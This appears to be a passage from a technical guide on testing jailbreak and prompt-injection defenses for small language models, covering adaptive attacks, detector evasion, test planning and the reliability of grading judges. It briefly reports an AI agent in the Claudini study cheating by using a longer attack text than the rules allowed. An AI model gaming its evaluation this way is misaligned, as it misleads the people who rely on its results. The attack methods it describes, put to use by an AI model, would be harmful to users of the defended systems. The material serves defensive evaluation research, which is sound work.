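Derya and Sunar propose a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which uses more of the model's processing. It measures how closely the activations for each of the last five tokens align with the model's refusal direction at three layers, giving a list f of 15 numbers. The refusal direction comes from the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

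RTV then measures how unusual this list is. For a group of example prompts with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together, the distance is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

A deviation counts for more if the examples rarely deviate that way. RTV computes d for harmless prompts and again for plain harmful ones, takes the smaller value, and flags the new prompt if that value exceeds a threshold. A plain harmful request can pass, because RTV leaves it to the model to refuse. RTV looks for prompts that resemble neither group, and the defender can calibrate it without jailbreak examples.

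With its threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the JBShield attacks. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 133. Derya and Sunar then designed two white-box attacks against RTV itself, which succeeded on 4% and 7% of 100 requests. The more successful attack took 515 optimization steps on average, about 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. Given the sample of 100 requests, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

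The researchers attribute the low rate to a conflict between two goals an attacker faces. They say that suppressing refusal moves the activations one way and looking harmless to RTV moves them the other. But the paper's formulas don't support this, because as written both goals push the activations at the first monitored layer in the same direction. The low rate may be due more to a difficult search than to an unavoidable conflict. Most searches ran close to the limit of 600 steps, and the researchers did not try a longer search.

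An attacker may not need to adapt to RTV. It caught 58% of 50 ordinary PAIR prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 97%, though JBShield had the advantage of examples from each attack family. Derya and Sunar did not report how many of the missed prompts produced harmful answers, so 42% is only an upper limit on PAIR's success rate. Even so, 7% is a poor estimate of the worst case when an old method gets past the detector so often. An obvious next test would be to run PAIR with RTV in place. All the results come from one model, Llama-3-8B.

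### Why the inventors' own test is not enough

Like JBShield and Circuit Breakers, Data Sentinel had faced demanding tests by its own designers. It was one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked. It prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a missing key as a sign that the text contains instructions. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, even when tested against GCG and some hand-designed adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time and made the protected model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

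Designers have a reason to stop attacking their own defense too early, because they want the attacks to fail. A badly tuned search can produce the same low attack success rate as a strong defense, as the step size in the Circuit Breakers test shows. Designers may also attack only the weaknesses they thought of while building the defense, which they have already tried to fix.

Designers have one advantage in testing their own defense, since nobody knows it better. Nasr and colleagues advise them to try to break it by hand, then release code that makes it easy for others to try. Schwinn and Geisler could test Circuit Breakers quickly because its designers had published both code and trained models. JBShield's designers had not published their adaptive attack, so outsiders can't tell why it failed.

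Outsiders who re-test defenses are biased too, because a broken defense makes a better paper than one that survived. Published re-tests therefore probably overstate how often defenses fail. This doesn't weaken a successful attack as evidence against a particular defense, but it makes the overall failure rate hard to judge. Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield as outsiders and RTV as its inventors, so their 46.2% for JBShield deserves more confidence than their 7% for RTV.

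### Qwen3-8B with an optimized system prompt

A model's safety training can look much weaker once someone searches for a way around it. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three programs that normally improve prompts for everyday tasks and set them to make answers more harmful. GPT-5.1 rated every answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous), and the programs used those ratings as feedback. On Qwen3-8B, the mean danger score rose from 0.090 to 0.792 with the most effective program and to 0.477 with the least effective. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the largest rise was from 0.046 to 0.347.

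The attacker in this experiment writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. A device owner or developer can do that, but someone using a finished chatbot usually can't. Qwen3-8B had no added defense, so the experiment tests only its safety training.

A danger score of 0.79 could mean that most answers were extremely harmful and a few were safe, or that nearly all were fairly harmful, so it is not equivalent to an ASR of 79%. The search also used the same judge that scored the final result, so some of the rise could come from answers that fooled the judge. The researchers read 25 of the rated answers and agreed with the scores. That makes a large error less likely, though 25 is a small sample for four models and three programs.

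### Prompt-injection defenses on Qwen3-4B

He et al. tested prompt-injection defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. They compared five families of static attacks with six adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks were all black-box and rewrote the planted text in response to what the assistant did. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

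| Defense on Qwen3-4B | Static attacks, average ASR | Adaptive attacks, average ASR | Worst adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% | 57.5% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 50.0% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

The static attacks ran on 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The adaptive attacks needed far more resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40 combinations, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. On its face, this difference in cases could explain why PIGuard's ASR rose from 3.3% to 50%.

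Without a defense, the average ASR was almost the same in both tests, which suggests that the adaptive test was not much harder overall. With PIGuard, the average rose tenfold, to slightly above the undefended model's. In the worst attack, PIGuard failed in 20 of the 40 cases and the undefended model in 23. The filter had learned to recognize the fixed attacks and gave almost no protection against rewritten ones.

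MetaSecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions inside the material it reads, did considerably better, reducing the worst result from 23 cases to 10. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, roughly halved the average ASR in both tests. PIGuard had a much lower ASR than Prompt Sandwiching under static attack, but twice the ASR under adaptive attack.

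He and colleagues were promoting a rival defense and had no reason to test these two leniently, which makes the partial success more credible. That success may not hold against a more determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues got past the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign model 96% of the time in a similar benchmark with up to 800 queries per case, while the comparable search on Qwen3-4B was limited to 200.

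The pattern was similar on Llama-3.1-8B, but the undefended model was harder to attack. Its average ASR under adaptive attack was 14.2%, compared with 18.8% for PIGuard and 5.0% for MetaSecAlign.

### Defenses that held up

RETA, the defense that He and colleagues propose, had the lowest averages in their tests. It trains the model to reason before each action about whether that action follows from the user's request, which an attacker can't change by rewording planted text. A second language model generates attacks as training examples and is rewarded for succeeding and for using strategies that earlier attacks had not covered.

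This variety seems to make RETA more resistant to adaptive attacks. The most effective adaptive search succeeded 50% of the time against a version of RETA trained only on fixed attacks, 17.5% against a version trained with the invented attacks, and 7.5% against the full method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest adaptive attack success rate against RETA was 5.0%. The 7.5% figure represents only 3 of 40 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could be as high as about 20%. Under adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B, RETA completed 55.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign.

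For jailbreaks, one of the best results on a small model comes from Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Their method, ACT, teaches a model to process a disguised harmful request as it would the plain one. For each pair of requests, training minimizes

the sum over layers ℓ and tokens t of ‖h_new(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h_old(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

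Here h_old is the activations for the plain request in the original model, and h_new is the activations for the disguised version in the model being trained. The sum covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, usually about six, between the user's message and the model's answer. If the original model would refuse the plain request, the new one should then refuse the disguised version too.

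Shah and colleagues trained each of five reasoning models on about 100 such pairs and 100 harmless prompts. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended one. On Qwen3-8B, the attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defense, 0% with ACT, and 30% with a related method that trains on the model's written answers instead of its activations. ACT lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by a few percentage points, but MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses more harmless requests.

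ACT can only reproduce refusals that the original model already makes. Many of the small models that Wang and colleagues tested answered plain harmful requests, so ACT would presumably have few refusals to reproduce in those models. ACT also worked less well against prompt injection. On Gemma-4-E4B, it resisted adaptive jailbreaks but not adaptive injections.

A defense for models that read both images and text also held up against its designers' white-box attack. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) measures how far a model's activations have moved in a direction typical of jailbreaks and removes that movement when it passes a threshold. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image patch optimized without regard to the defense succeeded 79% of the time on the undefended model and 12% on the defended one. A patch optimized with full knowledge of the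 defense succeeded 14% of the time. However, each attack used one patch for all 100 test examples, and an attacker who made a separate patch for each example might do better.

These results, like MTK's 17% in the earlier test on Llama 2, come from the defenses' own designers. They are much better evidence than a low score on old prompts, but JBShield also had a result of this kind.

Some prompt-injection defenses avoid the problem by limiting what untrusted text can influence. CaMeL and IPIGuard have the assistant plan its actions before it reads any outside material, so planted instructions can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues left out such defenses because the attacks they used would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The protection applies only to tasks the assistant can plan in advance, which excludes requests such as "do what this email asks". It also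 depends on trusting the user's request, so it can't defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

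## Planning an adaptive test of a small model

Developers can avoid most of the faults in the earlier tests by settling the design before they see any results. They should first write down the claim that the test is meant to support, including the exact copy of the model (with its quantization), the version of the defense, the attacker's access and the number of tries per behavior. A tester could refute a claim such as "A user who sees only the model's answers, but knows how the filter works, can elicit fewer than 10% of these behaviors within 500 queries."

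The defense must then stay fixed, because any patch restarts the adaptive test.

### Behaviors and baselines

Next, the tester fixes the list of behaviors and holds some out for the final test. The attack's designers can experiment freely on the rest. On the held-out behaviors, they can search for new prompts but can't redesign the attack. The defense's designers shouldn't train on the held-out behaviors. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, uses ten scenarios for development and 21 others for the final test.

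An attack's success on the development cases can be a poor guide to its success on new ones. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote new attack algorithms against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard model, using a single harmful request for development. Three existing algorithms optimized almost perfectly for that request but succeeded on only 30% to 48% of 40 held-out requests. The best algorithms from two agent runs did less well on the development request but succeeded on 75% and 80% of the held-out ones.

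Every attack must also run on the undefended model, with the same budget and a fresh search. Xu and colleagues summarize the comparison as

defense success rate = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the ASR without the defense and α_d is the ASR with it. A drop from 60% to 15% and a drop from 4% to 1% both give 75%, but on 100 behaviors the second is a difference of only three and could easily be chance. Testers should therefore report both ASRs as well.

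To keep their test informative, Jain and colleagues aimed for scenarios with an ASR of 30% to 70% when the same model played attacker and defender. But the final ASR then describes only the selected tasks, which may be harder or easier than those real attackers attempt.

### Three sets of attacks

The tester runs static, generic optimized and adaptive attacks on the same held-out behaviors. Existing toolkits can supply most of the static and generic optimized attacks. *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides 19 attacks and 12 defenses, and *TeleAI-Safety* provides 19 attacks, 29 defenses and a fixed set of 342 harmful samples.

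A toolkit's default settings may not produce the kind of attack the tester wants. In their benchmark of 49 models, Shen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to generate the attack prompts for every target. This made the comparison more uniform, but prompts optimized on one model are only transferred attacks when used on another. For an adaptive test, the tester has to rerun the search against the defended system.

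The adaptive attack then changes that search to suit the defense, as the tests of MTK and JBShield did. A behavior counts as broken if any of the three sets of attacks breaks it.

Testers should save the prompts that succeed, but a model that later blocks them isn't necessarily safer. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times on each of three models. The attacks worked in 67% of trials on the model they had first succeeded on and in 12% of trials on the other two. The replay used a strict rule for success, which may have lowered both figures. Still, if a third of replays can fail on an unchanged model, a few failures after an update don't show that the update fixed anything.

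### Choosing the attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe four kinds of attacker. The budgets in the table come from their tests, except for GCG's, which is the standard setting.

| Attacker | Access needed | Budget | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search, such as GCG | Weights, and usually gradients through any detector | 500 steps with 512 candidates each | GPU time on the target model |
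| Search guided by a language model | Outputs, and ideally a filter's score | Up to 800 queries | Calls to the attacking model |
| Learned attacker, trained by reinforcement learning | Outputs and a score for each try | 32 sessions of five tries | Training the attacking model |
| People | A way to submit text, and ideally a description of the defense | $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges | Time and skill |

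They recommend the last three because gradient methods are still unreliable on text. Gradient search is easy to run on a small open-weight model, so it is worth including, but not as the only attack.

The search guided by a language model usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and its results varied greatly between runs. A tester limited to 800 queries may therefore do better with four independent runs of 200 than with one long run.

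The choice of attacking model also matters. In tests by Jain and colleagues against the same three defenders, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 17% of its attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12% and GPT-5.4 in 5%. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, although with three times the budget. An attacking model may refuse to write attacks, which would make a defense look better than it is.

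### What a failed search shows

Standard GCG, like the first embedding search, was a weak attack on Circuit Breakers. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) ran it on a version of Llama-3-8B with that defense, and it broke 2% of 200 HarmBench behaviors. They then changed how GCG evaluated candidate prompts, keeping its other settings, and the ASR rose to 23%. On the behaviors they had already broken on the unprotected model, reusing information from those attacks raised it to 50%.

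Standard GCG's main weakness was its scoring rule, which can give a prompt a high score even if the model's full answer is harmless. On the unprotected Llama-3-8B, random edits scored with a new rule did much better than gradient-guided edits scored with GCG's rule.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much a failed run should change our minds. If the behaviors in the 2% were also among the 23%, standard GCG found 2 of every 23 behaviors known to be breakable and missed 91%. It would of course miss every unbreakable behavior. Suppose we start with even odds that a particular behavior is unbreakable. After a failed run, the probability is

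1 / (1 + 0.91) ≈ 52%

so the failure tells us almost nothing. If more than 23% of the behaviors were breakable, as the later 100% result against Circuit Breakers suggests, it tells us even less.

A failed attack is more informative on a model where the same optimizer usually succeeds. On the undefended Vicuna-7B, standard GCG broke 86% of behaviors and the improved version broke 95%, so the standard version missed only about 9% of the behaviors known to be breakable. By the same calculation, a failed run on that model would raise the probability that a behavior can't be broken from 50% to about 91%. But a high success rate on the undefended model doesn't guarantee that the optimizer works well against the defense. Standard GCG broke 35% of behaviors on the undefended Llama-3-8B, and its scoring problem became much worse once Circuit Breakers was added.

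### The cost of computation

A standard GCG run tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, so it evaluates 256,000 prompts per behavior. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with N parameters, T tokens per prompt and Q prompts, the total is about

2 × N × T × Q operations

The table assumes 100 tokens per prompt, including the target text, and a data-center GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It leaves out the 500 gradient calculations, which would add less than 1%.

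| Model size | Operations per behavior | GPU time per behavior | GPU time for 100 behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 8 billion | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.5 hours | 10 days |

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, 100 behaviors would cost about $11, $85 and $750. Real runs are slower because software rarely uses a GPU this efficiently, but even at five times the estimated time, the test of the 1-billion-parameter model would take less than a day on one GPU. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two 80 GB GPUs to hold its 16-bit weights.

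Other attacks can take far fewer tokens and much less time. Xu and colleagues measured the average token use and running time of 13 attacks on Llama-3-8B. A fixed template that disguises the request as code took about 900 tokens and 15 seconds. PAIR took 74,000 tokens and just under two minutes, and the most resource-intensive attack took 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes.

An adaptive search against a 1-billion-parameter model needs only about a seventieth of the computation that the same search needs against a 70-billion-parameter model. Developers of the smaller model therefore have much less reason to skip an adaptive test, even if limited compute might reasonably restrict developers of the larger model to a small test.

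### Is expertise the real constraint?

One objection is that a small model saves computation, but an adaptive test mainly takes human work. Someone has to study the defense, find its weak point and build an attack around it, which takes about as long for a small model as for a large one. Past work on breaking defenses supports this objection. Derya and Sunar had to reconstruct an attack on JBShield, and the people in Nasr and colleagues' contest collectively did better than the automated search.

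AI agents can now do part of this work. The agents in *Claudini* started with more than 30 published attacks and repeatedly wrote new versions, tested them and studied the results. They developed some of their algorithms on the simple task of forcing a model to produce set text, using three undefended models of about 7 billion parameters. *Claudini* then used those algorithms for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, which the agents had never attacked. The best algorithm succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best succeeded 92% of the time with a limit of 10¹⁷ operations per attack, about a quarter of the estimate above for a standard GCG run.

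The researchers argue that every new defense should, at a minimum, withstand attacks of this kind. That seems reasonable for open-weight models, but the agents still depended on human expertise. They mostly recombined published ideas and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks, and people chose the task and the scoring rule. In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements began to cheat, for example by using a longer attack text than the rules allowed. Its results improved on the development request but not on held-out requests.

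A shortage of expertise justifies a modest adaptive test, but not skipping optimized attacks altogether. Running an existing optimizer with the defense switched on takes little new expertise, and this broke RPO 96% of the time.

### Rounds and stopping rules

Jain and colleagues measured how much extra rounds help an attacker that learns from each answer. They ran 945 contests in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender. In one of the 21 scenarios, the defender was a coding assistant that had to keep a previous user's password secret. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all earlier answers, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier rounds. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

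| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have concluded that all three models were almost immune. If attackers had succeeded independently in each round at the first round's rate of 0.3%, they would have won about 4.7% of contests by round 15. They actually won more than twice that share because they learned from earlier answers. In a separate comparison with 15 tries per contest, attackers won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they couldn't.

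The final figures are still lower bounds, because the researchers stopped at round 15 to limit computation, before the attacks had stopped working. Rounds 11 to 15 produced 23 of the 108 successes. The ASR also depends on how they scored the outputs. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues reports a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, and a broader scoring rule in the later paper would raise the number of successes from 108 to 152.

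These figures come from large models and mostly cover planted instructions and leaked secrets, so they don't predict the ASR of jailbreaks on a small model. The smallest model in the study, gpt-oss-20b, did much worse: when it played both attacker and defender, the attacker won 402 of 1,050 contests (38%).

Another experiment in the same study shows why a claim should state whether each try starts a new conversation. The ASR was 57% when the defender started fresh each time and 31% when it had access to the earlier rounds. Users can usually open a new chat, so testing in one long conversation could make the model look safer than it is. But Crescendo needs a continuing conversation, so a chatbot should be tested both ways.

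The tester should set the budget and the stopping rule in advance. A sensible rule is to stop work on a behavior after the first confirmed success and otherwise use the whole budget, even if the defense looks strong early on. Nasr and colleagues suggest a useful minimum budget when they say that a defense offers no real computational security if a GPU cluster can defeat it in 24 hours.

Results are easiest to interpret as a curve. If q_b is the number of queries needed to break behavior b, then

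ASR(q) = (number of behaviors with q_b ≤ q) / (total number of behaviors)

A curve of attack success rate against query budget counts unbroken behaviors in the denominator at every budget. The median number of queries to success leaves those behaviors out, so it can look low even when most attacks fail. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the robustness claim shouldn't extend to larger budgets.

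### Outside attackers and harmless requests

People outside the defense team should also attack the system, with access to its code and a full description. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organized, 21 teams submitted attack programs that all used gpt-oss-20b. The programs' success rates differed by up to 23 percentage points, so one outside team may not be enough. Paying outsiders for each success gives them a reason to keep trying.

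The tester also has to count the harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, with and without the defense. Some of the harmless requests should imitate the style of jailbreaks, and each should get only one try. In the same competition, one team's defense gave satisfactory answers to 71% of ordinary requests on the first attempt and to 90% when it was allowed up to three, so the second figure leaves out many failures that a user would have noticed.

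On a phone, memory and delay also matter. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the Llama Guard filter added about 15 GB of memory, and Aligner, which rewrites answers, added about 30 seconds per request. Few phones could spare that much memory, and few users would accept that delay, however low the ASR.

### A worked plan for an invented model

All details and results in this example are invented. A company runs a chatbot built on a public 3-billion-parameter model, with added safety training and an input filter. The attacker sees only the chatbot's answers but knows how the defense works and can practice on the public model. The company wants to know how many harmful behaviors such an attacker can elicit with at most 500 queries per behavior.

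1. The testers freeze the exact 4-bit copy, the filter and the sampling settings.
2. They choose 30 behaviors for development and hold out 100 others.
3. They run every attack on the chatbot with and without the defense, searching afresh each time where the attack uses feedback.
4. They stop work on a behavior after the first confirmed success or when its budget runs out.
5. Four outside testers spend ten hours each on 25 of the held-out behaviors.
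6. The chatbot also answers 300 harmless requests once each, half of them written in the style of jailbreaks.

The table shows how many of the 100 held-out behaviors each attack broke.

| Attack (invented results) | Queries per behavior | Broken without the defense | Broken with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Static prompts | 20 | 41 | 3 |
| Prompts optimized on the public model | 5 | 46 | 6 |
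| Generic search | 500 | 76 | 17 |
| Adaptive search | 500 | 80 | 38 |
| Any of these | 1,026 | 86 | 41 |

The defense success rate, as Xu and colleagues measure it, is 93% against static prompts and 53% against the adaptive search. A company that reported only the 93% figure would badly mislead its customers.

The adaptive search produced this curve:

| Queries allowed (invented results) | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
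|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken without the defense | 14 | 39 | 62 | 71 | 78 | 80 |
| Broken with the defense | 1 | 5 | 14 | 21 | 32 | 38 |

The undefended curve has nearly leveled off, but the defended one is still rising. The defense therefore slows the attacker down, and part of its apparent benefit might disappear with a larger budget.

The outside testers broke 14 of their 25 behaviors, including six that no automated attack had broken. This raises the number of behaviors known to be breakable from 41 to 47. The defense increased wrong refusals from 3 to 5 of the 150 ordinary requests, and from 6 to 22 of the 150 requests written in jailbreak style.

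For this version of the chatbot and behaviors like these, the strongest claim the results support is "The defense cut the share of behaviors that our adaptive search broke within 500 queries from 80% to 38%, but the share was still rising, and all our attacks together broke at least 47%." The results don't support "resists jailbreaks" or "blocks 97% of attacks". With 100 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval around the adaptive search's 38% runs from about 29% to 48%.

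## Checking the judge that counts the successes

The confidence interval in the invented example allows for chance in the choice of behaviors, but it assumes that the judge scored every output correctly. Real judges count some failed attacks as successes and some successful attacks as failures, and the resulting error can be larger than the effect of the defense.

### Three kinds of judge

The oldest method is refusal-phrase matching. A program looks for stock refusal phrases, usually at the start of the answer, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, but an answer without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a dangerous advertisement and wrote a safety warning instead. The warning contained no stock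 phrase, so it was counted as a successful jailbreak.

Phrase matching is an especially bad choice for very small or heavily quantized models, which often produce nonsense. In a test by Davis and colleagues, it scored all 34 incoherent answers as successes. The result can also depend on where the tester cuts the answer off. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that the number of tokens generated could change the ASR under phrase matching by up to 30%, and that earlier papers had not standardized this number.

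A second kind of judge is a classifier trained for the task. The HarmBench classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify whether an answer carries out a given behavior. Guard models such as Llama Guard often do the same job.

The third kind is an ordinary chat model prompted to grade the answer. Some of these judges give a single yes or no, and others break the decision into parts. With StrongREJECT's rubric, the judge first decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each one.

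*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers, using the same 27-billion-parameter chat model for the five judges that needed one. On the larger set, JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%. JADES may have had some advantage there because its designers created that set, but the three ranked in the same order on the smaller set, ahead of judges that prompt for one overall verdict.

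Judges sometimes disagree because they define a harmful answer differently, not because one of them has made a mistake. One judge may count an answer as harmful if the model shows willingness to help, while another may count it only if it contains usable information. A tester has to choose a definition before measuring how often a judge is wrong.

### Precision, recall and false positive rate

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 answers. Three people labeled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The table shows the HarmBench classifier's results, with counts reconstructed from the published rates.

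| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 263 | 7 | 270 |
| People say harmless | 52 | 274 | 326 |
| Total | 315 | 281 | 596 |

Three measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful: 263 / 315 = 0.835.
- Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags: 263 / 270 = 0.974.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags: 52 / 326 = 0.16.

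The total of 270 harmful answers follows from another judge's results in the study. That judge correctly flagged 47 answers with a recall of 0.174 (47 / 0.174 ≈ 270). Davis and colleagues report counts for the HarmBench data that add up to the same 270 and 326.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be misleading when one kind of answer is much more common than the other. In Mu's smaller set, only 73 of 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every answer harmless would have been 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successful jailbreaks.

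### One set of answers, five success rates

The next table gives results for five judges on the HarmBench answers. The first row uses counts from Davis and colleagues, and the other rows use Gao's figures. The last column shows the ASR a paper would report if it used that row's judge. According to the human labels, the correct figure is 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Reported ASR |
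|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0.631 | 0.900 | 44% | 65% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% |

The answers are the same in every row, but the reported ASR ranges from 3% to 65% depending on the judge. A paper could therefore describe the same model as nearly unbreakable or very weak.

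The two Qwen judges have the highest precision but are the least useful, because they flag answers so rarely that they miss 83% and 94% of the harmful ones. Harmless framing around a harmful answer can also mislead judges.

Gao used only one dataset, which Mazeika and colleagues had built to validate the HarmBench classifier, so the classifier may perform better on it than on other data. Gao also did not tune the prompts for the chat models, and better wording might have raised their recall. Tests by Davis and colleagues suggest that low recall is not limited to one prompt. They asked three newer chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters a one-line yes-or-no question, and recall on the HarmBench answers was 0.01, 0.03 and 0.59.

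Larger chat models have done much better. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 prompt-response pairs for JailbreakBench. GPT-4 missed 9.1% of the harmful responses and had a false positive rate of 10.0%, while Llama-3-70B missed 5.5% and had a false positive rate of 11.6%. Llama-3-8B often refused to act as a judge. A small model's own safety training may therefore partly explain its low recall, since a judge has to read and engage with harmful text.

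A structured prompt may not make a weak judge reliable either. The StrongREJECT rubric came second in Mu's comparison, where a 27-billion-parameter model applied it. When Davis and colleagues gave the rubric to their smaller models, recall on the HarmBench answers was between 0.13 and 0.23. The datasets and cutoffs differed, so model size may not be the whole explanation. For a team that wants to do everything on one cheap GPU, a trained classifier looks safer.

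### From the reported ASR to the true one

If A is the true ASR, s is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate, the judge should on average report

reported ASR = s × A + f × (1 − A)

The first term counts harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With Gao's figures, the formula gives these results:

| True ASR | HarmBench classifier reports | Qwen2.5-7B reports |
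|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 9% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% |

Suppose a defense lowers the true ASR by nine-tenths, from 50% to 5%. With the classifier as judge, the measured ASR would fall by only about two-thirds, from 57% to 20%, so judge error would make a good defense look mediocre. With the Qwen judge, it would fall from 9% to 2%, so the defense would look excellent, but the undefended model would look fairly safe too.

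Gao suggests correcting for false positives by multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This works fairly well for the classifier when the true ASR is 50%, since the reported 57% × 0.835 is about 47%. When the true ASR is 5%, the reported 20% × 0.835 is about 17%, more than three times the true rate.

But precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the classifier catches about 49 of them but also flags about 152 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 24% of the flagged answers are harmful, so the right multiplier is 0.24. The published 0.835 came from a set in which 45% of the answers were harmful. The published precision is therefore most misleading for good defenses, because they make harmful answers rare.

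Rearranging the formula gives a correction without this fault:

A = (reported ASR − f) / (s − f)

For the classifier, the calculation is (0.20 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16) ≈ 0.05. For the Qwen judge, the unrounded figures give (0.0174 − 0.0092) / (0.174 − 0.0092) ≈ 0.05. The two estimates are now about the same, although they originally differed by a factor of more than ten.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language-model judges. In the paper's simulations, this correction stayed unbiased when the share of positive cases differed between the human-labeled set and the test set, while three other corrections did not.

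### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The correction removes a bias, but it adds uncertainty. If the judge scores n answers in the test, and people have labeled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful answers to measure the judge's errors, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected ASR as approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − A)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + A² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where r is the reported ASR. The division by (s − f)² does the damage. When recall is barely higher than the false positive rate, a small error in anything above the line becomes a large error in the result.

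Suppose the classifier flags 20 of 100 answers. With a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues add, the 95% confidence interval for the true ASR runs from 0% to about 17%. If the Qwen judge flags 2 of 100, the interval runs from 0% to about 39%. The estimated ASR before that adjustment is near 5% in both cases, but the second result would be compatible with a defense that fails more than a third of the time.

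A tester who can pay for human labels can use them to measure the judge or to estimate the ASR directly from a random sample of the test answers. The same formula can compare the two, given the classifier's error rates, a fixed number of labels and unlimited judged answers. Measuring the judge gives about half the variance of direct labeling when the true ASR is 50%, but about four times the variance when it is 5%. Direct labeling is therefore the better choice for a defense that seems to be working.

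### When the outputs change

The correction assumes that the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same in the new test as in the labeled set. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in length, style or type of prompt can make this assumption false.

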